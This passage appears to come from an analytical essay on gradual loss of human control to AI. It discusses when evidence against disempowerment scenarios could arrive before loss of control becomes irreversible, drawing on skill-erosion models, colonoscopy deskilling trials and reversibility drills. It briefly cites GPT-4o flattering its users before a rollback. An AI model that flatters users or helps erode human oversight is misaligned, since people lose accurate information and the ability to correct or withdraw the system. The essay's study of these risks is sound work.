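Evidence against the concentrated version would have to show that people outside the elite still have influence. For example, voters might impose a heavy tax on the owners of AI companies, over the owners' objections, when the economy no longer needed most voters' work. If the owners paid it year after year, most people would have kept real influence after losing their economic leverage.

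## Which observations could arrive before irreversibility

Loss of control becomes irreversible when humans no longer have a realistic way to regain the influence they lost. An observation that arrives after that point might settle an argument, but nobody could use it to change course.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines a permanent loss as one in which people have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Heavy dependence on AI does not meet this definition by itself. For example, a hospital that needs two years to train staff to work without AI depends on it for those two years, but can still end that dependence.

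A high cost is not enough to make a change irreversible either. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves what it calls the irreversibility of automation: once an AI system does a job more cheaply than a person, allowing for risk, an employer who minimises costs never goes back to the person. However, the proof assumes that the person's costs and the organisation's constraints stay the same. This kind of irreversibility therefore depends on prices, and a new law or better training could change the result.

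A legal right can create the opposite mistake. A parliament might keep the power to switch off the AI systems that run the electricity grid, but if all the engineers who could run the grid without them had retired, using that power would cause blackouts. Similarly, the terminal state that Moon and Boudreaux describe, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything, shows who holds power but not whether anyone else could realistically get it back.

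Nobody can observe the point of irreversibility directly. A society that has not regained its influence after thirty years might still do so later, so anyone who claims the loss is permanent has to explain why no realistic way to reverse it remains. Recovery is easier to interpret, because if people regain their influence over something, their loss of influence over it was not irreversible.

The point of irreversibility may also come well before anything looks wrong. In a forum discussion about two years after "What failure looks like," a reader asked why people could not keep working on alignment and replace faulty AI systems with better ones. Christiano replied that they might try and keep failing, and that there might be little time. He thought it plausible that massive investment in the problem would begin only five to ten years before a "singularity," a period of explosive growth driven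 by AI. He had left the aftermath out of the essay because by then "all of the high-stakes decisions are behind us." Everything might look fine to people who could no longer perceive or affect much of what was happening. He added that this view depends on his expectation that growth will accelerate enormously.

If he is right, people should measure the time they have left to those decisions and not to the first visible disaster.

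### The timing condition

An observation can help people change course only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to restore < time left

where all the times run from the start of the problem, and "restore" means getting another way of working into operation.

OpenAI finished rolling back an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users about five days after the release began. That response would have been in time unless the point of irreversibility was less than a week away.

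In a slow case, suppose life satisfaction begins to fall by 0.05 points a year as AI takes over public services. Researchers need nine annual survey waves, spanning eight years, to have a good chance of detecting the decline. The government then takes three years to act, about as long as Australia's government took to act on Robodebt, and an assumed four more to train people and reopen offices. The total is 15 years.

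Restoration may also get harder the longer people rely on AI. If each year of reliance adds six months to the restoration time, a government that starts after 11 years needs 9.5 years instead of four, bringing the total to 20.5 years.

| Time left | Fast example | Slow example, fixed restoration time | Slow example, restoration gets harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | In time | Too late | Too late |
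| 10 years | In time | Too late | Too late |
| 20 years | In time | In time | Too late by six months |
| 40 years | In time | In time | In time |

Nobody knows how much time is left before loss of control becomes irreversible, so each response should be judged by how likely it is to come too late. If the slowest response takes about 20 years, someone who sees a 30% chance of irreversibility within 20 years should give that response about a 30% chance of coming too late.

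If surveys in many countries cut the time to detection from eight years to three, the last column's total falls by seven and a half years. Faster detection accounts for five of those years, and the other two and a half are saved because the government starts restoring before the work has become so hard.

The steps can also overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people can take precautions before they fully understand a danger. If the government began training staff after four years, when the survey results were worrying but not yet significant, the staff would be ready by year 10. The government could then switch as soon as it made its decision in year 11. The training might turn out to be unnecessary, but that would only waste money, not cause a disaster.

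### Why past reversals may not predict later ones

OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in a day because it still had that version. Michigan could go back to checking benefit claims by hand after two years with MiDAS, when many people still knew how. These reversals show that people can decide to withdraw a system, but they provide little evidence about how long restoration takes after the alternative has decayed. *AI Debris* (2026) calls this decay "capability debris." Organisations often expect human abilities to return once they remove an AI system, but they may find that they lack skilled staff, that nobody remembers the unwritten parts of the job, and that people no longer trust their own judgement.

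*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models how skill erosion could trap a workforce in reliance on AI. Each worker does a task either alone or with AI, and tends to copy colleagues who are doing better. The value of work done alone equals the worker's skill, which ranges from 0 to 1, while AI-assisted work has the same value whoever does it. Skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI.

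In Lambiotte's model, a workforce of experts adopts AI only when the value of AI-assisted work exceeds 1. But once everyone has lost their skill, they return to working without AI only if that value falls below about 0.32, under the model's standard settings. Between these two values, whichever way of working is already established can persist. The first people to give up AI do badly at first, and many return to it before they have relearned the job.

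The lower threshold depends on how quickly people relearn, not on how quickly they forget. Doubling relearning speed raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, so good retraining makes a return possible in more circumstances.

In another set of simulations, some workers occasionally tried the other way of working at random. The value of AI-assisted work rose from 0.6 to 1.2 for a time, perhaps because of low prices, then fell back. Assuming workers reconsider their methods about once a week, none of the 20 simulated workforces stayed dependent on AI after a 15-week boost, but all 20 did after a 17-week boost. Someone who had seen only the shorter boosts would have concluded that workers always go back to working without AI.

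Lambiotte did not fit the model to data and assumed all workers are alike, so the 17-week figure is not a forecast. But the simulations show how a long record of easy reversals could end abruptly.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Their equation for skill is

rate of change of H = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where H is skill from 0 to 1, D is the share of work people delegate to AI, α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. The first term is small when H is small, because people learn faster when they already know something to build on. In simulations, average skill settled at 0.59 when AI was 85% as capable as the best humans, and at 0.16 when it was 90% as capable.

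In Park and colleagues' model, people who stop delegating to AI completely can recover lost skill, but slowly. Going from 1% of full skill to 90% takes about 2.8 times as long as going from 50% to 90%. This is less pessimistic than the paper's own description, which calls recovery from near zero technically possible but extremely slow and says that even removing the AI cannot restore the lost skill. The recovery time in years depends on the speed of learning, which they estimate from school test scores only to within a factor of about five. Skill stays lost in the model mainly because people keep delegating to AI that is better than they are, and a law or a training programme could change that.

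### Evidence of lost skill

The best-known evidence that AI erodes professional skill comes from colonoscopies in Poland. Endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, look for growths called adenomas that can become cancerous. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious areas on the screen as they work.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that compared examinations done without AI in the three months before four centres introduced it and in the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

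According to The Hospitalist, once the centres had AI, they randomly chose which examinations to do with it. The before-and-after comparison was still not randomised, so differences in patients or season may have affected the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. The researchers were also surprised that detection fell more at centres that had started with higher rates. Part of this could be chance, since a centre that had an unusually good three months by luck would probably do worse in the next three anyway.

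In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial published in June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

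| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it, but this result calls for the same caution as surveys that find no decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval still allows a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors might have been improving with practice anyway, which would hide some loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

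The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, doctors regain this skill very quickly, at least when they were already skilled before using AI and had used it for months.

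People who learn with AI from the beginning are a harder case, but some of the evidence about them is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of only six endoscopists, found that trainees who had learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally.

In all these studies, the doctor still performed the examination. Skills may fade more when a machine does the whole task. Park and colleagues cite simulator tests in which airline pilots kept most of their ability to fly by hand, but 38% failed basic tasks that required keeping track of what the aircraft was doing. They also cite an experiment in which students who practised with GPT-4 scored 17% lower than others on an exam without it. Students who got only hints from the AI did not do worse, so the loss seems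 to depend on how much of the thinking people hand over.

### Reversibility drills

A reversibility drill is a set period in which an organisation runs without its AI. It measures the time to restore, the third part of the timing condition, before an emergency.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) explains why a written plan is not enough. Firms often name human oversight as their protection if an AI system fails, but this works only if enough people are available, can still do the job without AI, and practise often enough to stay good at it. The paper calls a firm's fallback "fictional" if the firm has let the old process decay.

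Organisations already prepare for the loss of older technology in this way. Many hospitals rehearse working on paper in case their electronic records fail. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. In 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS, the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, which it had dropped in the 1990s. The last phase of the Norwegian trial was in effect a drill for working without AI, but a small one because the doctors gave up only a detection aid.

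The two-week annual drill suggested earlier for hospitals and banks would show how far output falls at first, but it might not show how long recovery takes. If a department managed 60% of its normal output in the first week, 80% in the fourth and 95% in the tenth, a two-week drill would miss most of the recovery. Some drills therefore need to last for months.

A drill in one department can also give false reassurance. Ten hospitals could each pass by borrowing the same 20 experienced nurses, but if all ten lost their AI at once, at most one or two could cope. Organisations should record who does the work during a drill and whether those people learned it before the AI arrived. In Lambiotte's simulations, two workforces with the same average skill and the same share of AI users could end up in opposite states. Skill counted about three times as much towards a return when the people who had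 it were still working without AI.

Regular practice without AI also helps preserve skill. In simulations by Park and colleagues, people who did 20% of their tasks without AI kept 92% more skill than those in the baseline. But if people get half as much done without AI, spending 20% of their time that way reduces a firm's output by 10%. Two weeks of drills a year would reduce it by about 2%. Firms under pressure may skip even these drills unless a regulator requires them, so if a competitive industry kept running serious drills for years, that would be some evidence against the fourth claim.

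### Comparing the six kinds of observation

The table ranks the observations by how much they could count against the scenarios when dependence is heavy, meaning that AI does most of the work and few people could do it without AI. "Strong" means a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, "moderate" about 0.5, and "weak" 0.7 or more. The ratings are judgements, consistent with the illustrative figures in earlier examples.

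| Observation | Claim tested | Delay | Strength now | Strength under heavy dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People withdraw faulty AI systems and restore another way of working | 3: deployments become too costly to undo | Hours to about three years | Weak | Strong |
| Reviewers keep stopping wrong decisions | 2: human decisions become nominal | A year for one result, ten for a trend | Weak | Strong |
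| Costly restrictions on AI survive competition | 4: collective resistance fails | Four to six years per contract | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Direct measures show that people still have influence | 2, and 5 if they regain lost influence | A year to more than a decade | Weak | Strong |
| Metrics keep tracking what people want | 1: proxies part from real goals | Ten months to twenty years | Weak to moderate | Strong for the welfare-loss version only |
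| Surveys show no decline in wellbeing | 1 | About eight years | Weak | Moderate for the welfare-loss version only |

Surveys come last because people can get used to worse lives, and because AI systems might influence their answers.

### Early but weak, strong but late

Most observations available now are weak evidence against these scenarios, because the scenarios allow for good early years. The strongest observations can be made only once society depends heavily on AI, and by then there may be little time left before the loss of control is irreversible. For example, a ten-year test of human vetoes that begins when AI already does most of the work might end after the important decisions had been made.

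One way around this is to look for programs that already depend heavily on AI or other automation, such as South Africa's relief grant. Switching the grant to human assessors would provide useful evidence now. It would still be easier than the same reversal in a society that relied on AI everywhere, because the government could hire people who had learned similar work elsewhere.

Another way is to compare departments that have relied on AI for different lengths of time. If those with ten years of reliance recovered in drills as quickly as those with one, the third claim would look less likely long before the whole economy was dependent. This comparison could mislead, because in both the models by Lambiotte and by Park and colleagues, things can look fine until shortly before a collapse. But real workforces vary more than simulated ones, so some would probably reach the threshold early and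 fail their drills, which would warn the rest. That warning would be less reliable if everyone adopted the same AI systems at about the same time.

The timing condition also applies to single decisions. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes studying whether trades, loans and fraud decisions become irreversible in practice before anyone has properly reviewed them. A bank could measure this today by comparing how long its staff take to review a payment with how long they have to recall it. If the gap between the two kept shrinking as the bank automated more, that would be an early sign that staff were losing the practical ability to veto payments.

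Early tests are also more informative when an organisation fails them, as in the earlier example of the agency and its little-used chatbot. Nearly everyone would expect an organisation to pass a drill in its first year or two of using AI, so a pass is weak evidence. A failure would be alarming, but the people who used to do the work would still be around to teach others how.
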